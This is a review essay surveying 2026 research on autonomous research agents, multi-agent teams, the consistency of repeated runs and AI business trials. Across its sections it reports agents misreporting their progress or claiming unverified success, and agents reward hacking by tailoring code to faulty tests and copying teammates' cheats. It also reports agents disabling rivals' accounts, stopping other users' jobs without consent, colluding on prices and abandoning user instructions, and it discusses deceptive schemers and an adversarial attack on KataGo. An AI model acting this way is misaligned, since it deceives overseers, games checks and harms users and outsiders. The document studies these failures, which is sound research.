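All of these experiments ran on computers, with no time limit and with hardware chosen in consultation with the scientists. Limited testing therefore can't be the whole explanation here either. The grading was strict, since a single failed item failed the whole paper. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work.

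Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from a different company rejudge 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many as the first judge but ranked the developers in the same order. The share of papers that fail therefore depends heavily on the judge.

They also traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, an accuracy figure might be real but belong to a different version of the program. Such a number is harder to catch than an invented one. A simple search for the number in the agent's files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these errors.

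Agents also overstate their progress while they work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with the logged results of 119 runs on tasks such as chip design and training language models. Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments but read, judged and kept the results of only 30. Some of the others may have been faulty and rightly discarded, but an agent wastes any experiment whose results it doesn't read.

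An agent may reach a correct result but give a wrong explanation for it. *Position* (2026) reports a test in which three of five agents defended physically incorrect accounts of why their chosen solutions worked.

Requiring agents to connect claims to evidence seems to help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight tasks when none had passed verification. The gap closed once the software required verification. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the evidence for each claim. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims were wrong or impossible to verify, fewer than in three comparison systems. Most of the improvement came from better records, which make errors easier to find but don't prevent them.

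### Cheap checking in mathematics

A mathematician can determine whether a proof is valid without running an experiment, and a program such as Lean can do much of the checking. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for people to check the same proof repeatedly by hand.

Only some of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 had been checked in this way. The company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated both the argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on.

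Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. But one mistake caused all three withdrawals, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the episode provides little evidence of how much Lean lowers the error rate.

Someone also has to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code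 covered every main result.

Checking can also need a large computer, though that is much easier to arrange than a second clinical trial. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician it asked to check the code ran out of computer memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Reporting only successes also does less harm in mathematics than in noisy experiments, where the best of a thousand results may be due to luck alone. OpenAI published ten proofs in August 2026 and put the cost of each below $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. That number matters for estimating the model's success rate, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed.

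### Whether cheap checking explains AI's progress

AI seems to have advanced fastest on tasks where results are easy to check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that automated discovery already outperforms human experts where a program can score the result. Easy checking can help during training, when developers can score millions of attempts automatically, and during use, when an agent can discard its failures before anyone sees them.

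But mathematics has other advantages. A problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it, so the information limit hardly applies, and AI companies have spent heavily on mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has also become good at proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. An agent writing such a proof has no program to reject its bad steps, so checking during the work can't explain all of its skill. Checking during training still might, if skill learned on checkable problems carries over to prose proofs.

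Progress is also easier to measure where results are easy to check, which could make other fields look slower than they are. Measurements can overstate progress, too. In ResearchArena, an evaluation that the survey describes, automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviews that also examined the underlying files showed that these scores were too high.

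Easy checking is probably a major cause of the pattern, but comparing fields can't show how much it contributes. A better test would be to train the same model on the same subject with and without an automatic checker. The computer experiments in *Into the Unknown* also suggest that even when a test is easy to run, someone still has to judge whether it answers the question.

### How far the limit can loosen

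The ten days of waiting in the opening example can be shortened. If the agent can run ten one-day experiments at once, the wait falls to one day and the project runs about 92 times faster than the original. If a simulator can instead replace eight of the ten experiments, the project runs about 48 times faster. Better design can also reduce the number of tests. To find one contaminated ingredient among 64, an agent could need up to 63 tests if it checked them separately, but only six if it tested half of them together and kept halving the suspect group.

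Laboratories have automated parts of this process for years. Luo and colleagues cite a "Robot Scientist" from 2009 that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. They also describe Robin, a 2025 system that proposes possible drugs and revises its ideas based on laboratory tests that people still carry out. Robots can work overnight, but yeast still takes the same time to grow, and neither example shows how much faster a whole project became.

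The best recent evidence for better use of scarce experiments is the heat-flow test that Clark quotes, in which two models overcame a faulty simulator with four further experiments. Designing better experiments is also a research problem. In one of their 15 problems, Lee and colleagues start from an existing method for choosing the next X-ray measurement and ask for a faster one. No agent's paper met all the conditions.

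Simulators work best where many past measurements exist to test them against, as in weather forecasting. In a new field, an agent that searches a simulator for exceptional results may instead find results caused by the simulator's errors. Some waiting also can't be shortened, since a trial of a drug's effects after one year takes at least a year. If just one of the ten days in the example can't be shortened, the project can never run more than a hundred times faster.

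## Experiments on agents working in teams

An agent that is short of time can split a job among copies of itself. Ten copies can read ten documents at once, but their decisions may not fit together. Researchers measure this by giving the same work to one agent and to a team and comparing the results.

### Why copies coordinate badly

Copies of a model have the same training, but each sees only what is in its own context window. They can send messages to fill the gaps, but messages use tokens and time and may arrive after the recipient has acted. Coding agents also often work on separate copies of a program, so one agent can't check whether another has made a change it promised.

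A group of agents can hold all the facts it needs and still choose badly. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts for the better one were split among them. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents with all the facts nearly always chose it.

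Copies also share blind spots, because the same training and similar instructions lead them to the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 gave their version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue of limited capacity with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. A copy's second opinion is therefore weaker evidence than an independent one, and voting over repeated runs is limited for the same reason.

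### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

Suppose an online shop's program has a function that returns an order's total in dollars. Agent A has to make it return whole cents instead, so it changes the function and updates the three places that use it. Agent B has to add free delivery for orders above $50, so it writes a rule that compares the total with 50. Each agent works on its own copy of the program, and each agent's tests pass.

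Software then merges the two copies and reports no conflict, because the agents edited different lines. But a $12 order now has a total of 1,200, which is more than 50, so the shop delivers it free and B's test for small orders fails. A couldn't update a rule that didn't exist in its copy, and B relied on a function that still returned dollars in its own. A message about the change to cents would have prevented this if B had acted on it, but telling each other which lines they were editing wouldn't have.

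*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports a similar failure in teams that programmed an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. In the teams of eight, one agent had instructions to pass the tax on unrounded, and the next had instructions to round every figure once, at the end. In the smaller teams, a single agent had both instructions. Three taxes of 1.4 cents add up to 3 cents if the program rounds each one, but 4 cents if it rounds only the sum. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run but never agreed on it.

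### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well pairs of agents avoid such failures, using 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. For each starting version of a library, programmers wrote a pool of small features and tests for each one. They also wrote a single solution containing every feature in the pool, showing that the features are compatible. Each task consists of two features from the same pool. In 77% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents have to plan around each other's changes.

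Each agent sees only its own feature, works on its own copy of the code and can message its partner at any time. Software then merges the two results, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes both sets of tests. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Like agents A and B, the pairs agreed more easily on where to edit than on what the code should do.

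Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts to find the underlying causes:

- Wrong expectations of the partner caused 42% of the failures. In one case, an agent had read its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist.
- Broken commitments caused 32%. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it done, but the merged program didn't contain it.
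- Poor communication caused 26%. One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

With only 50 cases, the order of the three is uncertain. But better messages alone would probably have prevented fewer than half of the failures.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, part of the decline came from having more to build. But if features succeeded or failed independently, doubling their number would have reduced success only to about 47% (0.686²), not 30%.

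Better organisation can close the gap between pairs and single agents. *Relic* (2026) compares results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. A single agent completed 26 and ordinary pairs completed 13, so the newer model still did worse in pairs. Pairs that used the Relic system to organise their work completed 28.

### What the coordination looks like

Destefanis and Aste logged the messages and file operations in 1,902 runs by agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When each agent held part of a specification, teams of two sent an average of 6 messages per run, teams of four sent 29 and teams of eight sent 71. For each ordered pair of sender and recipient, that is 3.1 messages in teams of two and 1.3 in teams of eight. Much of the growth in total messages came from introductions early in the run. On a longer task, teams of eight and sixteen both sent about 47 messages, because the larger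 teams mostly addressed everyone at once.

The agents that sent the most messages were often the least useful. In the eight-agent teams, four agents had no part of the specification, and they sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. No leader emerged in any team. Calling one agent the coordinator in its instructions did not make it a centre of communication or reliably improve success.

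Requiring eight-agent teams to share information through files cut the tokens they wrote by about 42% on the specification task. The same requirement increased the tokens written by 10% on a task where agents already passed their work along in files. How much teams write also varies between batches of runs. In one extreme case, the same set-up averaged 31 messages per run in one batch and 2 in another.

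### Agents that serve different users

The agents in CooperBench have a common goal, but agents that share a calendar or budget often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation in 77 scenarios with up to five models. It compared a coordinator, which is a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

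In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, the team that could send messages achieved 30%, and the team that could not achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Many agents in larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16.

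Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size. This is consistent with Destefanis and Aste's result, because the leads in their experiment had little more than a title, while these leads had the definite task of getting the most value from the budget.

In another group, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic. An agent had to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient before a deadline and find the displaced patient a new time. The facts about a patient's urgency were either all in one call or spread over two to five calls. The table shows the percentage of cases in which both patients got an appointment.

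| Model | Coordinator, one call | Team, one call | Coordinator, scattered | Team, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

The GPT teams fell furthest behind their coordinators when facts were scattered, but missing information doesn't explain every failure. In 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's teams missed, the agent handling the patient had all the facts and still didn't book a visit in time. Opus 5's teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Stricter instructions, including a rule to book before ending the call, raised their success across all clinic scenarios from 70.5%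 to 95.3%. A coordinator without those instructions reached 84.3%.

Timing mattered more when agents arranged group meals and trips. One user's request, such as for only a side dish, was almost always sent before another agent placed the order, but it had entered that agent's context window by then in only 47% to 67% of runs. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged.

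### Limits of skill and conflicts of interest

Agents fail to coordinate for lack of skill when some plan would satisfy all of them but they don't find it. Every task in CooperBench has such a plan. If no plan would satisfy every agent, they have a conflict of interest, and someone has to decide who loses.

The shared token budget was too small for every researcher to get tokens, whoever divided it. But the coordinator faced the same shortage and still achieved much more, so the shortage alone can't explain the teams' poor results. Group results can also hide harm to individual users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

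Anthropic created a more direct conflict by telling three agents to each rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents with better social skills therefore limit the damage, but they can't give all three users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, for example, the agents held a speed contest and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

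Agents that coordinate well can also harm outsiders. In a simulated market, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a channel, they still matched each other's prices through the public listings.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad methods from their teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program fails. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it made its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

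When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of submitted code, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one line in the teams' instructions, which said that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

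Some problems may invite more cheating, which could inflate that comparison. A further experiment controlled for this by planting records with different numbers of cheats. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

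Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission, since a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But even when a cheat is rejected, other agents can still see code that passes the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, cheating reached 30% when planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. In small teams, warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted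 one.

Agents were less likely to break the rules in a fresh context. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen a cheat get accepted cheated on the next problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. New agents that received only their notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate when there had been no earlier cheat.

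In most of these experiments, researchers used one model, planted the first cheat and gave agents a test that no program could pass without cheating. The results show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it starts in ordinary work. Agents sometimes look for shortcuts even without a faulty test. Destefanis and Aste's teams opened a decoy of the hidden grading file in 80% of 244 runs, though nobody had told them to look for it.

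### Work that gains from a team

Large teams can now finish work that is out of reach for one agent. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working in parallel found the proof 88 hours after the project began. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. At 80 tokens per second, one agent would need more than 50 years to write that much. People helped organise the work by giving groups different versions of the problem, moving agents to the most promising version and passing useful ideas between groups. Lean then checked the proof.

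Controlled experiments show that how a team is organised matters as much as its size. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 100 agents built on a small model on 12 tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code. On 10 of the 12 tasks, the best of ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 agents working alone. The best team of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they were compared, by 8% to 30%.

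Their explanation is that collaboration raises the average score, while separate teams provide several results to choose from. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts averages

μ + σa<sub>N</sub>,

where a<sub>N</sub> is the average highest of N standard normal draws, about 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of 100 agents should therefore score about 81.7 and the best of ten teams about 92.1, an advantage of 13%. The measured advantage was 17%. A single team of 100 produces only one result, and its members tend to copy each other and settle on one approach.

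Without a reliable scorer, choosing the best team's work is hard. Teams can also be expensive. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt programs whose code they couldn't see. Teams with a lead and several workers beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much, so part of the gain may come from extra computing. Using workers only to investigate the program and plan gave the same score as using them at every stage, at half the cost. Cheaper models helped as planners, but when they wrote the code, the team scored lower than the lead model working alone.

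Teams therefore gain most when members can search separately and someone can check or combine what they find, and lose most when members make decisions that depend on each other's unfinished work. Newer models may narrow this difference. In simulated physical tasks, *CoCoBench* (2026) found that average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the strongest models' success rates stayed fairly steady.

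Agents can also succeed at combining their work by avoiding collaboration. When Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game, swarms of older models left most of their proposed changes unmerged. Swarms of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Every swarm still produced a bad game.

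## Repeated-run experiments: are failures random or systematic?

Suppose two agents each fail 30% of their tasks. One fails the same tasks on every run, while the other has a 30% chance of failing any task, so its failures vary from run to run. Distinguishing the two requires running every task several times.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a score they call outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, the score is

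the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

The predictable agent has a p of 0 or 1 on every task, so it scores 1. The erratic agent has a p of 0.7 on every task, so it scores 0.4², or 0.16. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so a high score isn't a sign of skill.

| | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
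| Tasks completed at least once in four runs | 70% | 99% |
| Tasks completed in all four runs | 70% | 24% |
| Failures when a majority of three runs decides | 30% | 22% |

A majority vote of three runs is wrong when at least two of them fail. For the erratic agent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%, and with five runs it falls to about 16%. Voting doesn't help the predictable agent, and it can make results worse on tasks that an agent fails more often than not. If an agent fails a task 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 65% of the time.

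### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which of these two patterns the errors of AI models follow. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the target. Variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0 (every error repeats) to 1 (every error comes from scatter).

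If an agent passes a software test in a share q of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error gives q, so error-incoherence equals the chance that a rerun will pass. The erratic agent's error of 0.30 consists of 0.09 squared bias and 0.21 variance, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.7. The predictable agent has an error-incoherence of zero because it fails the same tests on every run.

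Hägele and colleagues estimated variance by running each fixed model repeatedly, usually at least 30 times per question, instead of retraining it on different data, as statisticians usually do. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one disconnection question, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers across runs.

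### The effects of longer reasoning and larger models

In every task and for every frontier model in the experiment, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. But models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy as the shorter ones. An unusually long run therefore suggests that another attempt might end differently, but not that this one is more likely to be wrong.

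The blog post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. The experiment doesn't rule this out. It also gives little reason to cut an agent's reasoning short, because when the researchers allowed more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

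Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more systematic as model size increased. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias shrank with size at a similar rate at all levels of difficulty, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions. Gemma 3 models showed much the same pattern, but Llama 3 models did not on the general-knowledge test.

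Model size had a clearer effect in a toy problem similar to finding the lowest point of a bowl. The researchers ran an ordinary program, called an optimizer, that moved step by step toward the bottom from 20,000 starting points. They trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own. Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased.

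Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. But every model learned from correct examples of a single goal, so the toy problem can't show how a model behaves after training on a wrong goal.

### Accidents or pursuit of a wrong aim

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures may resemble industrial accidents more than consistently pursuing a wrong aim. Some investigated incidents look like accidents. The researchers still worry about badly chosen training goals, because a model that learned such a goal perfectly would reproduce the mistake every time.

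In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM strongly criticizes this inference, arguing that the bias of small models isn't misalignment, because a model that always picks the same wrong answer in a chemistry exam probably lacks the knowledge to do better. RobertM concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. Members of the research team replied under the post that they trust measured trends more than thought experiments, since trends in total error have often held from toy systems up to large models. Their point is fair for total error but less convincing for the split between bias and variance, which has a much shorter record.

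Bias also depends on the target the researchers choose. If an agent embezzles money by a different route on each run, its errors look random when researchers record which accounts it used, but systematic when they record where the money ended up. Exam questions and software tests have an agreed target, but much of the work people give to agents does not.

RobertM also argues that the paper rules out by assumption deceptive schemers, systems that hide a wrong aim until they can act on it. The team answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. This is true only if the schemer acts on its aim in most runs. Suppose an agent carries out a careful plan towards a wrong aim in one run out of a hundred and does its job in the rest. Its error is 1%, of which 0.01 percentage points are squared bias and 0.99 are variance. Its error-incoherence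 is therefore 99%, even though it pursued a single aim throughout the harmful run.

The team accepted part of this criticism. They said "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, which is whether errors agree between runs, not whether the errors within one run fit together. They also agreed that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence, and revised their blog post. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another response, argues that the measure lumps together three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

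Rare failures can also cause most of the harm. If 99 random failures cost $1,000 each and one planned theft costs $1 million, the theft causes 91% of the loss. The share of failures that are random is therefore a poor measure of danger unless the cost of each kind is also measured.

A model's error-incoherence can rise even as the model improves. If squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.30 to 0.07, yet error-incoherence rises from 33% to 71%. The team responded that AI companies already work hard to reduce total error, and that they were asking what the remaining failures will look like. They conceded that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

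The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that a substantial part of these models' error on long tasks came from variation between runs. A single successful test was therefore weak evidence that the next run would succeed.

### Consistency in newer agents

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 research tasks that involved web browsing and files, and on 26 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

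Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero to minimize randomness in how it picks words. Small differences in how computers round and schedule calculations still caused some variation.

Rabanser and colleagues used twelve measures. Four covered consistency: whether the agent got the same outcome, whether it used the same mix of actions in the same order (two measures), and how much its use of time and money varied. Three covered robustness to faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Three covered the agent's confidence, and two covered how often it broke rules and how much harm that did.

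Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved slightly, much less than accuracy did. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on the research tasks.

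The agents were probably even less consistent than their scores suggest. With only five runs, results often match by chance, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. The erratic agent from the opening example would score about 0.33 on average instead of its true 0.16. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents more consistent than they are in normal use.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. Part of the reason may also be that a weak model fails hard tasks every time, which counts as consistency. The measures still depend partly on accuracy, although the researchers describe them as independent of it. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task scores 0.81 for consistency, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.16.

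Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency on the research tasks, which come in three levels of difficulty, usually either rose steadily or fell steadily as difficulty increased, depending on the model. Variation did not generally peak at medium difficulty, as it would if agents nearly always passed easy tasks and failed hard ones. An overseer therefore cannot predict how repeatable a result will be from the task's difficulty alone.

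Other measures improved more. Recent models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, though on the research tasks some of the newest had become worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Most models handled tool faults well. Many still had trouble when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, so a company that tests one wording many times may miss failures that occur when customers use different wording.

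### Easy questions asked repeatedly

Even on simple questions, the best models of late 2026 don't always repeat their successes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer consistently across the variants and repeated attempts.

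The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter rule, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The top scorer was GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

When the benchmark gave credit for succeeding at least once in several attempts, all five models scored 100%. Their failures were therefore mostly erratic. They could do the tasks but did not always do so. The same was true of weaker models. Among 12 representative models, scores for succeeding at least once ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while scores for succeeding consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

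The exam concentrates on known weak points, so these figures don't represent easy questions in general, and a model's error rate on everyday requests could be far lower. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had answered it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd.

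Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

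### Blind spots and the limits of voting

Repeated runs can reduce erratic errors at a predictable rate. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set on graduate-level science and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts:

error = bias² + variance/E.

For the erratic agent, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and the total error from 0.30 to about 0.11. Voting can do better, because the agent is right more often than not on every task, so a vote over enough runs would almost always choose the right answer.

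Voting is harder when an agent takes actions, because the votes have to come before any step that the agent can't undo. For example, an agent can draft a refund decision three times and compare the drafts, but it has to do this before it pays the refund. Each vote also adds to the cost. Finally, voting requires results that someone can compare, which is difficult with long reports or computer programs because three of them may differ in hundreds of ways without any being wrong.

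A vote also will not help when most runs make the same mistake. Switching from one company's model to another's is unlikely to be enough, because different models often share weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, 61.8% of the counting questions were missed by every model in an early round of testing. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgments with those of people in published experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments.

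A vote among models with different strengths can also miss the right answer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual questions, such as counting tangled loops. People averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best model, answered 10.6% correctly and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of question. The models mostly succeeded on different questions, so a model with the right answer would usually have been the only one voting for it.

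A clear case of systematic failure comes from the board game Go. In research published from 2022 onwards, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program played poorly by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help during play.

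Rerunning KataGo or polling several copies would hardly have helped, because nearly every copy would have made the same mistake. Ordinary testing had also missed the weakness, since normal opponents almost never create the positions that expose it. An agent can therefore be highly consistent on thousands of test tasks and still fail almost every time in a situation the tests left out.

A blind spot can be hard to remove even when researchers know about it. By 2024, they had tried three defences, including training the program on the trap itself and changing the design of its neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

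## Trials in which agents run real businesses

Tests can leave out the situations that expose a weakness, as they did with KataGo. In a business trial, customers, suppliers and officials create some of those situations. For example, an engineer at Anthropic asked the agent running the office shop for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent and its AI manager were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

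Business trials also involve real money, last for months and attract people who enjoy tricking the agents. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, helped set up all the trials described here. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), people usually tried to fool its agents several times a day at every site.

The trials were not repeated or compared with a human-run business, which makes it hard to establish what caused their results. The operators sometimes changed the model or the tools partway through, which makes it even harder. Andon Labs runs the businesses it reports on, and Anthropic reported on its own model. Journalists have visited some of the businesses, but they rely largely on the operators to explain what went wrong.

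### Project Vend: the first phase

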